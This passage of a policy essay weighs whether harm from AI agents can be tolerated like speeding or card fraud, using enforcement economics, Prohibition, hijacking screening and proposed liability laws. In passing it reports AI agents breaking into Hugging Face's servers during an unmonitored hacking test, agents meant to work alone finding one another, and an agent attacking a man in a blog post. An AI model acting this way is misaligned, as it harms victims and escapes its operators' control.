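A tolerated crime is conduct that stays illegal even though the authorities choose to leave much of it unpunished. Speeding is the most familiar example, and in the 1920s many Americans treated the ban on alcohol in much the same way. LockBit is different because police would arrest the men behind it if they could reach them. Societies have lived with tolerated crimes for years, so they might also be able to live with some harm from AI agents. Whether they can depends on why they tolerated those crimes and how much damage each offence could do.

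### When to stop enforcing a law

Becker had argued that some offenders should go unpunished because catching everyone costs too much. In *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, first published in 1970, his fellow economist Stigler (1974) turned this idea into a rule for enforcement agencies. Stigler wrote that the police could identify almost every speeding car if they had enough officers. He thought the hunts for Britain's Great Train Robbers and for Martin Luther King's killer showed that few crimes would stay unsolved if the state spent enough on them. But the state spends that much only on crimes of enormous importance. For the rest, it should stop spending when another dollar of enforcement would prevent less than a dollar of harm.

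The table shows how the rule works, using invented figures.

| Spent on enforcement | Harm that remains | Total cost to society |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $100 million | $100 million |
| $10 million | $60 million | $70 million |
| $20 million | $45 million | $65 million |
| $30 million | $40 million | $70 million |

The first $10 million prevents $40 million of harm and the second prevents $15 million, but the third prevents only $5 million. The state should therefore spend $20 million and tolerate the remaining $45 million of harm.

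Stigler's own example was counterfeiting. The US Secret Service reported that fake money had cost the public $1,658,100.75 in fiscal 1967, a figure he called "an excellent instance of counterfeit accuracy". He guessed that the agency spent half of its $17 million budget on the problem, or about five times the loss. The money may still have been well spent, because without the agents there would have been far more fake money. The agency should have asked whether spending one more dollar would reduce the loss by a dollar. Stigler complained that agencies tend to pursue many easy cases to improve their record, instead of going after the offenders who do the most damage.

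He also warned against making up for rare punishment with harsh punishment. If a thief will lose a hand for stealing $5, he might as well steal $5,000. Similarly, an operator who faces ruin over a minor incident with an agent has little reason to stop it from becoming a major one.

Stigler's other explanation for weak enforcement was that the public may not want the law enforced. Repealing a law is slow, but a legislature can cut the enforcement budget every year and a jury can acquit. If people decide that ordinary drinking or speeding isn't serious, the police have to concentrate on chronic drunks and very fast drivers. Stigler rather approved of this flexibility.

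### Prohibition

From January 1920 to December 1933, the US Constitution banned making, selling and transporting alcoholic drinks, but not drinking them. The government seems to have expected people to obey largely because the ban was in the Constitution. According to ATF's *Prohibition Unit Bureau of Internal Revenue U.S. Department of Treasury 1920-1926*, there was at first only enough money for token enforcement.

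The fullest official account is the Wickersham Commission's *Report on the Enforcement of the Prohibition Laws of the United States* (1931), which President Herbert Hoover's administration commissioned nine years into the ban. According to the report, the federal prohibition service had 1,512 enforcement staff in 1920 and 2,836 in 1930. The 1930 figure was one for every 43,000 of the country's roughly 123 million people, and these staff also had to help guard nearly 19,000 miles of borders. The Coast Guard and the customs service had more people, but they had other duties and didn't get on with the newer prohibition service.

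Many of the staff were poorly suited to the work. Most agents in 1920 earned between $1,200 and $2,000 a year, and the service did not train even its key men until 1927. That year the government made the staff take a civil service examination, and 59 percent of those who took it failed. On average, about 40 percent of enforcement jobs changed hands each year.

By June 1930 the service had made 17,972 appointments and dismissed 1,604 people for causes such as bribery, extortion and theft. That is about one dismissal for every 11 appointments, counting only people who were caught. The Wickersham Commission also found conspiracies that involved the police and prosecutors of whole communities, and politicians who collected regular payments from the liquor trade. In Becker's model, a bribe in effect reduces the penalty, so a bootlegger who can pay an agent $100 to ignore the crime has little reason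 to fear a $1,000 fine.

Even honest agents made so many arrests on weak evidence that judges and federal prosecutors learned to distrust them. They cared more about the number of arrests than about preparing important cases, a complaint Stigler later made about other agencies. Illegal searches and shootings turned many law-abiding people against the ban. Fewer than half the states paid for any enforcement of their own, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Twenty-First Amendment and the End of Prohibition, Part 2* (2023).

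### How much people drank

Nobody kept records of illegal sales during Prohibition, so economists have had to infer how much Americans drank from the effects of heavy drinking. In *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition* (1991), Miron and Zwiebel used statistics on deaths, mental illness and crime, such as deaths from cirrhosis of the liver and arrests for drunkenness. They measured how closely these figures followed alcohol consumption when the drink trade was legal, then worked backwards from the figures for the 1920s. They estimated that consumption first fell to about 30 percent of its pre-Prohibition level, then rose to 60 or 70 percent within several years.

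If that is right, drinking still fell by about a third under a small, corrupt and unpopular force. But the estimate relies on imperfect proxies. A damaged liver can partly recover when a person stops drinking, so cirrhosis deaths fall soon after consumption does. When people start drinking more, the extra deaths may take years or decades to appear. Cirrhosis figures from the late 1920s may therefore make Prohibition look more successful than it was. Arrests for drunkenness depend on police attitudes to drunks as well as on how many drunks there are.

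It is also hard to tell how much of the fall the ban caused. By April 1917, 26 states had their own prohibition laws, and Congress restricted alcohol further during the First World War. *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis* (Dills and Miron, 2003) found that the state laws had little effect on cirrhosis deaths, but that federal measures before 1920 may have contributed to a decline already under way. An earlier paper, *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption* (Miron, 1999), concluded that Prohibition had a modest effect and might even have increased drinking. Miron suggested that the ban may have made alcohol more attractive, or that bootleggers avoided taxes and regulations so cheaply that prices didn't rise much.

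*Did Prohibition Really Work?* takes the other side, treating the ban as a public health measure and pointing out that Americans went on drinking less long after repeal. Miron and Zwiebel also found that consumption was about the same just after repeal as just before it. The ban may have been preventing very little by then, or people may have lost the habit of drinking. Consumption probably fell sharply and then partly recovered, but it is uncertain how much of the fall was due to the ban.

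Prohibition changed what people drank as well as how much. *Alcohol Prohibition Was a Failure*, published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, reports that the price of beer rose by more than 700 percent, compared with 270 percent for spirits. Beer is bulky and hard to hide, and suppliers and drinkers moved towards spirits. Similarly, if the police pursued people through the records of companies that run AI models, some of those people might switch to open-weight models on their own machines.

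### Public demand and repeal

Both the seller and the buyer of illegal whisky were willing, and neither was going to call the police. The Wickersham Commission had a great deal of information about drinking in homes, clubs and hotels, and at parties given by people of high standing. It observed that "settled habits and social customs do not yield readily to legislative fiats".

Prohibition had once been popular, but its supporters wanted different things. Some believed nobody should drink at all, while others approved of moderate drinking and mainly wanted to close the saloons. Both groups supported the constitutional amendment, but once the saloons closed, many of the moderates lost interest in the law or began to break it.

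The commission admitted that no law is fully enforced, but it thought a law might be unenforceable if enormous numbers of convictions deterred few people and violations kept rising. It still opposed repeal, although several members wrote separately in favour of revising or abolishing the amendment. Its evidence nevertheless helped the campaign for repeal. Franklin Roosevelt ran against Prohibition in 1932, arguing that the ban encouraged crime and that the government needed the tax revenue during the Depression. He won easily, and repeal followed a year later. States could then regulate or ban alcohol as they liked.

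Prohibition, which people sometimes cite to show that banning a technology is hopeless, is reasonable evidence about bans on things that many people want. A law against owning open-weight models might well run into the same trouble. Prohibition is much weaker evidence about break-ins by AI agents, because the victims don't want them and have reason to report them, as Hugging Face did when OpenAI's agents got onto its servers.

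### Speeding

In April 1993 a group of Californians protested against the 55 mph speed limit by obeying it. They caused significant disruption and enraged the drivers around them, according to *Uncivil Obedience*, an article in the *Columbia Law Review*. Many drivers think they can ignore the speed limit, at least on some days. Cameras could catch far more of them at little cost, so the expense of policing only partly explains why societies tolerate speeding. Another reason is that people want to reach their destinations quickly.

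Speeding-related crashes killed 11,288 people in the United States in 2024, or 29 percent of all traffic deaths, according to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) fact sheet *Speeding* (2026). They also injured an estimated 317,000. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Reminds Drivers that Speeding Catches Up with You* (2026) gives an early estimate of 10,035 deaths for 2025.

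Slower driving would not have saved all of these people. NHTSA counts a crash as speeding-related if the police charged any driver in it with speeding, or noted that someone was racing or driving too fast for the conditions. Many of these drivers were also doing something else dangerous. In 2024, 37 percent of the speeding drivers in fatal crashes were over the usual legal limit for alcohol, compared with 17 percent of the other drivers. But even if speed caused only half of the deaths, Americans would be tolerating about 5,000 a year.

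Societies tolerate speeding partly because any one trip is very unlikely to end in disaster. In the first quarter of 2026, 0.99 people died for every 100 million miles that Americans drove. If 29 percent of those deaths involved speeding, there was about one speeding-related death for every 350 million miles. Most adults also drive, so the people who impose the risk mostly bear it too, and they want the freedom to drive a little too fast. Drivers must still carry licences and usually insurance, and the police stop the fastest.

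Speeding-related crashes also kill people a few at a time, across the country, though the total is about 27 a day even at the lower 2025 figure. If a single accident killed 10,000 people every January, voters would hardly accept it for the sake of faster commutes.

### Card fraud

Payment companies budget for crime more openly than governments do. According to *Global Card Fraud Losses at $33 Billion* (2026), a press release from the trade publication Nilson Report, payment-card fraud cost $33.41 billion worldwide in 2024, on card transactions worth $51.92 trillion. That is 6.4 cents for every $100, down from 6.6 cents the year before.

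Card fraud rates differ between countries. The Nilson Report's *Card Fraud Losses Worldwide in 2023* gives US losses of $14.32 billion on $13.007 trillion, or 11 cents per $100. In Australia the rate was about 7.2 cents per $100 in the 2025 financial year, according to AusPayNet's *FY25 Payment Fraud Snapshot*.

One reason for accepting these losses is that preventing them would cost more, as the finance writer Patrick McKenzie argues in *The optimal amount of fraud is non-zero*. A shop that insisted on shaking every customer's hand before a sale would stop most international fraud gangs, but it would also lose most of its customers. Even asking for a billing address drives some honest buyers away. McKenzie compares a fraud manager who aims for zero fraud to a marketing manager who wants to spend nothing on marketing.

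When a thief uses a stolen credit card in the United States, the bank usually refunds the cardholder. The bank recovers the money from the company that processed the payment, which recovers it from the shop. Most shops treat the loss as a routine business expense.

How much fraud a shop should accept depends on its profit margin. Suppose that an order is worth $1, that the shop keeps a margin m after paying for the goods, and that the order has a probability q of being fraudulent. An honest order earns m. A fraudulent one costs the shop the goods, worth 1 − m. The expected profit is

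(1 − q) × m − q × (1 − m) = m − q.

Ignoring fees and other costs, the shop should accept the order whenever the chance of fraud is smaller than its margin. A software company with a 90 percent margin could accept some very suspicious orders, while a shop that makes 10 percent on game consoles has to be much more careful. This fits McKenzie's observation that businesses with high margins tolerate more fraud.

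### When nobody will change the law

Tolerance can also spare politicians from having to change a law. In 2007 the law professor Tim Wu wrote a *Slate* series, "American Lawbreaking", about laws that Americans routinely break without consequences. Wu argued that in most cases political institutions had failed to adapt to a social change or to agree on a compromise, so officials left the old law in place and stopped applying it to most people. In his view, the cost of enforcement did not fully explain why these laws went unenforced.

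Copyright is one of Wu's examples. In Slate's *Tolerated Use* (2007), he guessed that only traffic laws were broken more often than copyright law. People infringed copyright by making a mix CD for a friend or watching old MTV clips on YouTube. Congress could have legalized these uses, but that would have meant a fight with the entertainment industry. It was easier for everyone if copyright owners complained about some uses and ignored the rest.

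This arrangement can last a long time, and it lets people try a new technology before anyone has worked out the rules for it. But it leaves officials free to choose whom to punish, and people cannot tell from the statute what they may actually do. American policy on rogue agents could easily follow the same pattern. If Congress can't agree on a law, prosecutors may have a broad computer-crime statute but seldom use it against companies whose agents break into computers. Companies would then learn what is allowed by watching what their competitors get away with.

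### Calculating residual harm

Residual harm, the harm left after enforcement, is the product of three quantities:

R = n × s × h.

Here n is the number of attempts in a year, s is the share that nobody stops, and h is the average harm from each attempt that succeeds. For rogue agents, an attempt can be any time an agent starts to do something damaging, even if no person wants the harm.

Suppose that criminals attempt 100,000 small frauds a year, that 1 percent succeed, and that each success costs the victim $1,000:

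R = 100,000 × 0.01 × $1,000 = $1 million.

Now suppose that cheap AI agents make 100 times as many attempts, while defences work as well as before:

R = 10,000,000 × 0.01 × $1,000 = $100 million.

The share that succeeds is still 1 percent and each victim still loses $1,000, but the total loss is 100 times as large. The defences would have to let through only one attempt in 10,000 to bring it back to $1 million. Across the whole card industry, the same hundredfold increase would turn a loss of 6.4 cents per $100 into $6.40. That is more than many shops earn on a sale, so shops would have to raise prices or turn away a lot of honest customers.

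European figures show a milder version of this. The Paypers' *EBA and ECB report flags stable fraud rates but rising losses* reports that fraud in the European Economic Area stayed at about 0.002 percent of the value of payments, including bank transfers as well as cards, between 2022 and 2024. Losses still rose 24 percent, from €3.4 billion to €4.2 billion. A steady rate is good news for a bank, but the number of victims can still rise.

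AI could also improve the defences. Visa (2026) says criminals are using AI to expand their scams. It also says some kinds of card fraud have fallen, largely because it blocked tens of millions of suspected attempts, though it has an interest in saying so. The Nilson Report's *Darwinium Fights Cyber Fraud from Generative AI* (2026) expected the global fraud rate to have fallen again in 2025, but named AI agents that shop for their owners as a new factor.

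Courts would find it harder than payment companies to keep up with a rise in crime. Polinsky and Shavell (1990), in *Enforcement Costs and the Optimal Magnitude and Probability of Fines*, distinguish fixed enforcement costs from those that rise with the number of offenders. A fraud filter is mostly a fixed cost, while each prosecution needs its own investigators and lawyers. If police make three arrests for every 1,000 computer crimes, and crimes grow 100-fold while the police budget stays the same, they will make about three arrests for every 100,000 crimes. The right fine for $10,000 of harm under Bentham's formula would then rise from about $3.3 million to $333 million, which hardly any offender could pay.

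A rise in h can do even more damage. Suppose there are only 100 attempts a year and 1 percent succeed, so that on average there is one success a year. If each success costs $1,000, the expected harm is

R = 100 × 0.01 × $1,000 = $1,000.

If each success costs $10 billion, which is the upper estimate for the ILOVEYOU worm, the expected harm is

R = 100 × 0.01 × $10 billion = $10 billion.

Bringing that back down to $1,000 would require defences that let through only one attempt in a billion, and nobody could show in advance that a safeguard was that reliable.

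The average also hides how much the number of successes can vary from year to year. If 100,000 small frauds each had an independent 1 percent chance of success, about 95 percent of years would have between 940 and 1,060 successes, which an insurer could price. With 100 attempts at something catrastrophic and the same odds, about 37 percent of years would have no successes, another 37 percent would have one, and the remaining 26 percent would have two or more. After a year with none, a government might cut its spending on safeguards even though it had only been lucky.

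Stigler's rule would justify spending billions of dollars to prevent losses of this size rather than tolerating them. In this example, halving the success rate of the $1,000 offences would save $500 a year, which isn't enough to pay for a detective, but halving it for the $10 billion offences would save an average of $5 billion a year.

### What made tolerance bearable

The tolerated losses that caused the least trouble were small, separate, insurable and reversible. Card fraud comes closest to having all four features. One stolen card number seldom bankrupts anyone, one theft doesn't usually cause another, the industry can predict its losses, and a bank can refund the money. Deaths from speeding are irreversible, but the crashes are separate, and insurers can estimate how many there will be. Prohibition was harder to bear because its harms did not stay separate. Each illegal sale contributed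 a little to gangs and bribes, which over the years damaged police forces and courts that everyone relied on.

Some harm from AI agents has all of these features. MJ Rathbun's attack on Scott Shambaugh was unpleasant, but it was one blog post about one man, and he could answer it. If an agent wrongly orders 50 pairs of shoes, its owner can send them back. Societies can probably tolerate a lot of harm like this, and trying to eliminate it would make agents less useful to honest people.

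The incidents may not stay separate, however. Two human drivers rarely speed because of the same fault, but a million agents may run on the same model and share a weakness. OpenAI's agents were supposed to work alone, but they found one another. If failures are linked, an insurer that covers thousands of operators could face claims from most of them in the same week. Some losses are also irreversible. Hugging Face could replace its stolen passwords, but nobody can make stolen medical records private again once they are public.

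An offence may lose these features even if its legal definition stays the same. A government that tolerated the offence when it was minor may then have to stop tolerating it, as governments did with aircraft hijacking.

### Who bears the harm

A crime may look bearable because the people who decide to tolerate it don't suffer from it. During Prohibition, the wealthy could drink at private parties with little fear of the police. The Connecticut Digital Newspaper Project's *Prohibition in the United States* notes that for poor people, immigrants and Black people, possession of alcohol often led to arrest or worse, including violence from the Ku Klux Klan.

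The same objection applies to card fraud, though with less force. A shop that skips a check gains the extra sales and usually pays for the extra fraud, so it has good reason to choose a sensible level. That incentive is missing when somebody else pays. McKenzie gives the example of identity theft, in which companies can "spend other people's risk budgets" for their own benefit. Refunds aren't always automatic either. The Nilson Report lists a June 2026 story from *The Washington Post* about a victim who had to fight to get 1,700 fraudulent charges removed.

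The people who choose the precautions for AI agents are often not the ones who suffer the harm. OpenAI decided to test its agents without a monitor that could have stopped them, and Hugging Face suffered the break-in. Until May 2025, no federal crime covered publishing fake nudes of adults, and most of the people who found that gap tolerable were not in the pictures. A developer's claim that some harm is acceptable deserves little weight if the developer will not bear that harm.

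If developers and operators had to compensate the victims of their agents, they would be in much the same position as the shop. Compulsory insurance would help when a company was too small to pay. Neither measure would work for a $10 billion loss that exceeded both the company's assets and its insurance cover, because most of the cost would still fall on people who had never agreed to the risk.

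## Aircraft hijacking: from punishment to screening

In the late 1960s, American airlines treated hijacking as a routine business expense. It was already a crime punishable by death, but more than 120 hijackings still took place in five years. The wave ended in 1973, when the government made airlines search every passenger before boarding.

### The wave

The first recorded hijacking of an American airliner took place on May 1, 1961, when an electrician named Antulio Ramirez Ortiz held a knife to the pilot's throat on a flight from Miami to Key West and demanded to go to Havana. According to the design podcast 99% Invisible, he said he had been hired to assassinate Fidel Castro and wanted to warn him. That year, Congress made hijacking a federal crime with a minimum sentence of 20 years and a maximum of death.

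The economist William Landes, in *An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking, 1961-1976*, published in 1978, counted the hijackings that followed, including failed attempts.

| Period | US hijackings | Hijackings elsewhere | US offenders caught within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1961–1967 | 8 | 19 | 80% (1961–1965) |
| 1968–1972 | 124 | 174 | 45% on average |
| 1973–1976 | 11 | 56 | 100% |

Congress did not change the penalties during the wave, but the chance of getting caught varied. The authorities caught 15 percent of the 1968 offenders within a year, compared with 60 percent of the 1972 offenders. Until 1971, sentences were fairly low and varied widely. Foreign courts, which were more lenient than American ones, sentenced some of the hijackers.

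Most early hijackers wanted a free flight to Cuba. In 1969, 96 percent of hijackers were trying to get there. Some had political reasons, and others were escaping prosecution in the United States.

### Why the airlines complied

Airlines feared that searches would drive customers away. According to *The Skies Belong to Us* (Koerner, 2013), they spent heavily on lobbyists and could block any security measure that might inconvenience passengers. At a Senate hearing in July 1968, a senator suggested using metal detectors, which some prisons already had. Irving Ripp of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, replied that they would "scare the pants off people" (Koerner, 2013).

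Airlines also had a financial reason to resist screening. A hijacking cost an airline only $20,000 to $30,000, according to 99% Invisible. *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings* (Dugan, LaFree and Piquero, 2005) counts 39 attempts on flights from US airports in 1969, the worst year. At $30,000 each, they would have cost about $1.2 million. Screening cost airlines and airports about $72 million in 1974, roughly 60 times as much. This comparison leaves out the danger to passengers.

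Airlines therefore made hijackings as painless as they could. In November 1968 Eastern Air Lines told its crews to comply with an armed hijacker's demands and not to try to disarm anyone. Cockpits carried charts of the Caribbean whatever the destination, and pilots had cards with phrases for talking to Spanish-speaking hijackers.

This was a sensible way to protect the people on any one flight, as long as the hijacker only wanted transport. But it made hijackings likely to succeed, and success attracted imitators. A 1986 study by Holden, summarized by Dugan and colleagues, estimated that each successful US hijacking for transport led to 0.75 further attempts, and each successful one for extortion led to two.

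If a share s of attempts succeeds and each success inspires k more, then each attempt leads on average to

k × s

new ones. For transport, k is 0.75, so imitation alone could not have kept the wave going even if every attempt had succeeded. For extortion, k is 2, and the number of attempts would grow if more than half succeeded. An airline that gave in to a demand for money was therefore creating a risk for other airlines too.

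### Searching some of the passengers

The FAA first looked for a method that most passengers would not notice. Its chief psychologist, John Dailey, studied past hijackers and drew up a checklist of suspicious behaviour, such as avoiding eye contact or showing little concern about luggage. In a 1969 trial, the checklist selected 1,268 of 226,000 passengers for a search with a metal detector, and officers arrested 24 of them on weapons or drug charges.

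Airlines began using the checklist voluntarily that November. There was only one hijacking in American airspace in January 1970 and one in February. Cleaners found guns and knives in potted plants outside terminals, where would-be hijackers had perhaps abandoned them after seeing notices about the searches.

The system depended on ticket agents, who had thousands of customers to handle. In June 1970 the metal detector at a TWA gate in Phoenix was broken, and two overworked agents barely glanced at the passengers. One of the passengers, Arthur Barkley, was carrying a pistol, a razor and a can of gasoline. He hijacked the flight and demanded $100 million from the Supreme Court, which had refused to hear his case about a $471.78 tax bill. TWA brought him $100,750, which made him angrier.

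After Palestinian militants hijacked several airliners in September 1970, President Nixon ordered armed guards onto American flights. The government planned to have 4,000 of these sky marshals, but airlines fought the ticket tax that would have paid for them, and the force never grew beyond about 1,200. American airlines made 5.1 million departures in 1970, or about 14,000 a day, so 800 marshals who each took two flights a day could have covered about 11 percent of them. Koerner is therefore too pessimistic in calling the odds of a marshal and a hijacker sharing a flight infinitesimal even with 4,000 marshals, though a hijacker still had a good chance of meeting none.

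In June 1971 Gregory White walked across the tarmac at Chicago's O'Hare airport with a pistol hidden in an umbrella and shot Howard Franks, the first passenger to die in the wave of hijackings. White had no ticket, so no agent had compared him with the checklist. TWA's spokesman asked, "How far can the airlines go?" and the airline refused to change its procedures.

The FAA ordered tighter screening in January 1972 but let airlines choose among several methods, including the behavioural checklist. Dugan and colleagues found no resulting fall in hijackings of flights from the United States.

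### Flight 49

In November 1972 three fugitives hijacked Southern Airways Flight 49 and threatened to crash it into a nuclear reactor at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, unless they received $10 million. The airline handed over about $2 million, which the hijackers did not count, and they flew on to Havana, where the Cuban authorities arrested them. CFR Education, a site run by the Council on Foreign Relations, links the introduction of full screening to the threat to the reactor.

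The FAA issued an emergency rule on December 5. From January 5, 1973, airlines had to inspect all carry-on bags and check every passenger with a metal detector or by hand. Anyone who refused a search could not board. From February 5, each of the country's 531 airports with airline service had to keep a law enforcement officer in the boarding area, according to a copy of the FAA's chronology posted by Aireform.

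Flight 49 changed the government's view of how much harm a hijacking might do. Officials who could tolerate the occasional diversion to Havana would not accept even a small chance of somebody flying an airliner into a reactor.

### What Landes measured

Landes's data include one US hijacking in 1973 and ten more by the autumn of 1976. Landes tested the effects of screening and punishment and found that both had worked, although the low counts alone suggest that only screening had.

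The study covered 143 hijackings. Sixteen annual totals were too few for a statistical analysis, so Landes used quarterly counts and also measured the gaps between successive hijackings, in days and in number of flights. If deterrence works, those gaps should grow when punishment becomes more likely or more severe.

Landes then estimated the separate effects of the chance of capture, the chance that a captured hijacker went to prison, and the length of the sentence. About half the quarters had no hijackings and hence no capture rate, so he filled those gaps with estimates. A burst of hijackings might also make the police more alert, which would hide the effect of deterrence. To reduce this problem, he compared hijackings with capture rates from earlier periods.

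Increases in all three were associated with fewer hijackings. The average chance of capture between 1968 and 1972 was 0.45. Landes estimated that if it had been 0.8, there would have been 68 to 78 fewer hijackings, a fall of 55 to 63 percent.

Measuring the effect of screening was harder, because a man who sees a metal detector and goes home does not appear in the statistics. Landes therefore used only the data up to the end of 1972 to predict what would have happened without screening, with the chance of capture staying at its 1972 level. The prediction was 52 to 71 hijackings between 1973 and the third quarter of 1976. The actual number was 11, so something had prevented between 41 and 60. (The paper's conclusion gives the upper figure as 67, but its cost estimates fit 60.)

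Next, he repeated the prediction using the actual capture rates after 1972. This separated the deterrent effect of the searches from that of the higher risk of being caught once a hijacking had begun. The searches accounted for about 55 percent of the prevented hijackings, and the higher risk of capture accounted for the rest. Screening also contributed to that risk, since a crew has less reason to believe a hijacker who claims to have a bomb if he has already been searched.

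The split is uncertain because Landes gives the 1972 capture rate as 0.60 in one place but uses 0.81 in the prediction. Starting from the lower rate would give more of the credit to improved capture.

### The price of a prevented hijacking

Screening cost $270 million over the period, in 1974 dollars. The government saved some money on sky marshals and other security staff, which reduced the net cost to $194.24 million. If screening prevented 60 hijackings, each one cost

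$194.24 million / 60 ≈ $3.24 million

to prevent. With 41 the cost was $4.74 million, and in the least favourable estimate, which credits screening only with deterring people at the gate, it was $9.25 million.

Landes called these costs enormous. They came to about 26 cents per passenger, while screening cut the chance of a flight being hijacked by between 1.2 and 3.4 in a million. Screening was therefore worth the money if being hijacked was at least as bad for the average passenger as losing between $77,000 and $219,000. Counting the time passengers spent waiting in line would raise that amount, but Landes had no figures for it.

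The calculation also leaves out people on the ground, which matters little if every hijacker wants to go to Havana but a great deal if one intends to crash into a nuclear reactor. If screening had prevented just one attack that would have killed 3,000 people, the whole programme would have cost about $65,000 per life saved, even if it had achieved nothing else.

### Other explanations

Landes tested the view that hijacking was a fad that would have faded anyway, using hijackings in other countries to measure the fad's strength. If the fad had been half as strong between 1968 and 1972, there would have been only 19 to 23 fewer US hijackings, a much smaller drop than a higher capture rate would have produced. Changes in American capture rates and sentences also had no significant effect on hijackings abroad, as one would expect if they were deterring American hijackers and not just coinciding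 with the end of the fad.

A stronger alternative explanation is that the United States and Cuba agreed in February 1973 to return hijackers or put them on trial. This closed the hijackers' main safe haven. The United States has never managed to do the same with ransomware gangs in Russia. But by 1972 only 25 percent of hijackers were heading for Cuba, so Landes reasoned that about three quarters of the deterrent effect of better capture was unrelated to the agreement.

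Cuba had become less attractive to hijackers well before then. Castro's secret police interrogated them for weeks, then sent them to a crowded hostel or, if they annoyed their interrogators, to brutal sugar-harvesting camps. Landes thinks news of this helped reduce the number of people who wanted to go. Koerner thinks it did little to slow the wave, because each hijacker expected to be the exception. Cuba also made hijacking a crime in October 1970. Dugan and colleagues' model implies that the rate of attempted diversions to Cuba then fell by about a third.

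They found a much larger change after February 1973, when the rate of attempts on flights from US airports fell by about 80 percent, other things being equal. But metal detectors, the agreement with Cuba and police at the gates all arrived within about a month, so their model could not separate the effects of the three. The improvement was not permanent. By their count, which includes private planes, there were 20 attempts in 1980 and 21 in 1983.

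The best evidence that punishment deterred hijackers comes from those who wanted money. In November 1971 a man known as D. B. Cooper parachuted from an airliner with $200,000 and disappeared. Seventeen others tried something similar, and all failed. Three died in shootings and 11 went to prison, for an average of 43 years. Holden's estimate for extortion implies that with one success in 18, each attempt would lead to only about 0.11 more. These attempts stopped by the end of 1972, before universal screening began. Engineers had also altered the planes' rear doors so that they would not open in flight, but Landes gives much of the credit to the risk of death or a long sentence.

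### Offenders who expected to die

On September 11, 2001, 19 al-Qaeda hijackers seized four airliners and killed nearly 3,000 people. Becker's model relies on the chance of punishment, p, and the penalty, f, to deter crime, but no court could punish men who planned to be dead within hours. Police could have stopped them only by discovering the plot beforehand.

The evidence that terrorists respond less to security measures is suggestive but weak. Dugan and colleagues found that the 1973 measures significantly reduced ordinary hijackings but not terrorist ones. But they had only 123 terrorist cases, and the difference between the two effects could easily be due to chance.

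The airlines' old policy of compliance had become official training, known as the Common Strategy. Crews learned to accommodate hijackers, land the plane and let the authorities handle the rest (9/11 Commission, 2004). The policy assumed that hijackers wanted something they could negotiate for. An FAA official told the commission that "suicide wasn't in the game plan". The commission's *The Four Flights* concludes that the strategy offered no defence against the 9/11 attacks. On the fourth plane, passengers learned by telephone what had happened to the other planes and fought back, and the plane never reached its target.

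Screening can stop someone whom no penalty deters, but all 19 of the September 11 hijackers got through the checkpoints. The rules allowed knives with blades shorter than four inches. The FAA had rejected a ban in 1993, partly because more sensitive metal detectors would have caused more false alarms and longer lines. The airlines flagged nine of the hijackers as possible risks, seven through a computer system and two because they gave inadequate identification. However, the FAA was mainly worried about bombs in luggage, so the airlines checked only the men's hold luggage, and four of the nine had none.

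The FAA had considered the possibility of suicide hijackings since at least 1998. The 9/11 Commission's *The Aviation Security System and the 9/11 Attacks* reports that the agency told airlines in 2000 and early 2001 that it had "no indication that any group is currently thinking in that direction". Yet the threat to Oak Ridge had been a main reason for installing the gates, and in 1970 the military had sent four fighter jets after Barkley in case he crashed his plane into a populated area. By 2001 the United States had gone about a decade without a successful domestic hijacking, and many officials took this as proof that the checkpoints worked. They had based their estimate of the harm from an average hijacking, h in the formula for residual harm, on cases in which the hijacker wanted to live.

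### Gates in AI

Screening worked because a hijacker had to board at one of only 531 airports, and the 1973 rule covered them all. Some parts of AI development have similar checkpoints. Only a few companies can afford the data centres needed to train the most capable models, so a government could require tests before training or release. A company that runs its own model can also check customers' requests and guard the connection between a test environment and the internet, which OpenAI failed to do. An open-weight model can be checked before its developer publishes it, but there is no checkpoint between a downloaded copy and the person who runs it at home. Banks and hosting companies can still turn an agent away, though an agent with stolen credentials may get past them. Screening AI would also be harder than screening passengers for guns. Airlines could ban guns from the cabin with little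 inconvenience to honest passengers, but the skill that lets an agent find and repair a weakness in a company's software also lets it break in.

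## Proposals to extend the criminal law

Congress made hijacking a federal crime within months of the first case in 1961, but a break-in by an AI agent is probably a crime only if some person meant it to happen. Since the attack on Hugging Face, lawmakers and academics have proposed several ways to change that. Most address the fourth of the six conditions, that an offence must cover what the company or user did. They differ on whom to charge and whether the defendant must have been at fault.

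| Proposal | Who would answer | What the prosecutor or victim must prove | What it repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Operators and developers | Knowledge or recklessness (operators); poor safeguards (developers) | The missing offence |
| Florida's corporate penalties | Whoever had practical control | That the system's design or settings helped the crime happen | The missing offence and weak penalties |
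| Failure-to-prevent offence | The company that developed and deployed the AI | Serious harm by the AI | The missing offence |
| AI as an employee | The company that controls the AI and benefits from it | A crime by the AI, with an inferred state of mind | The missing guilty mind |
| Strict liability for users | The user | That the user's agent did it | The missing guilty mind |
| Strict civil liability | The developer | That the AI caused the harm | Weak financial incentives |
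| Punishing the AI | The AI system | A crime by the AI | The lack of a guilty person to charge |

### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced this bill on October 1, 2026, in a news release carried by Targeted News Service. Graham (2026) wrote that day in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that the senators had introduced it, but LaCasse reported a day later in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that they were planning to. If the bill hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

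The bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the law under which a jury convicted Morris. The fullest account of its fault standards comes from a Taiwanese journalist, 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*. A developer would be criminally and civilly liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards against hacking in place. An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), Hawley described the bill more simply, saying it would make companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment.

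The differences between these descriptions could decide a case. "Should have known" describes negligence, or ordinary carelessness, whereas a reckless developer has to be aware of the risk. An operator who knows that an agent will do damage is much more culpable than one who ignores the possibility. OpenAI was both the developer and the operator of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. As the developer, it certainly knew they could hack, because it was testing their hacking ability, so a trial would focus on its safeguards. As the operator, it would probably avoid conviction if prosecutors had to prove that it knew an attack was coming, but not if they only had to prove recklessness.

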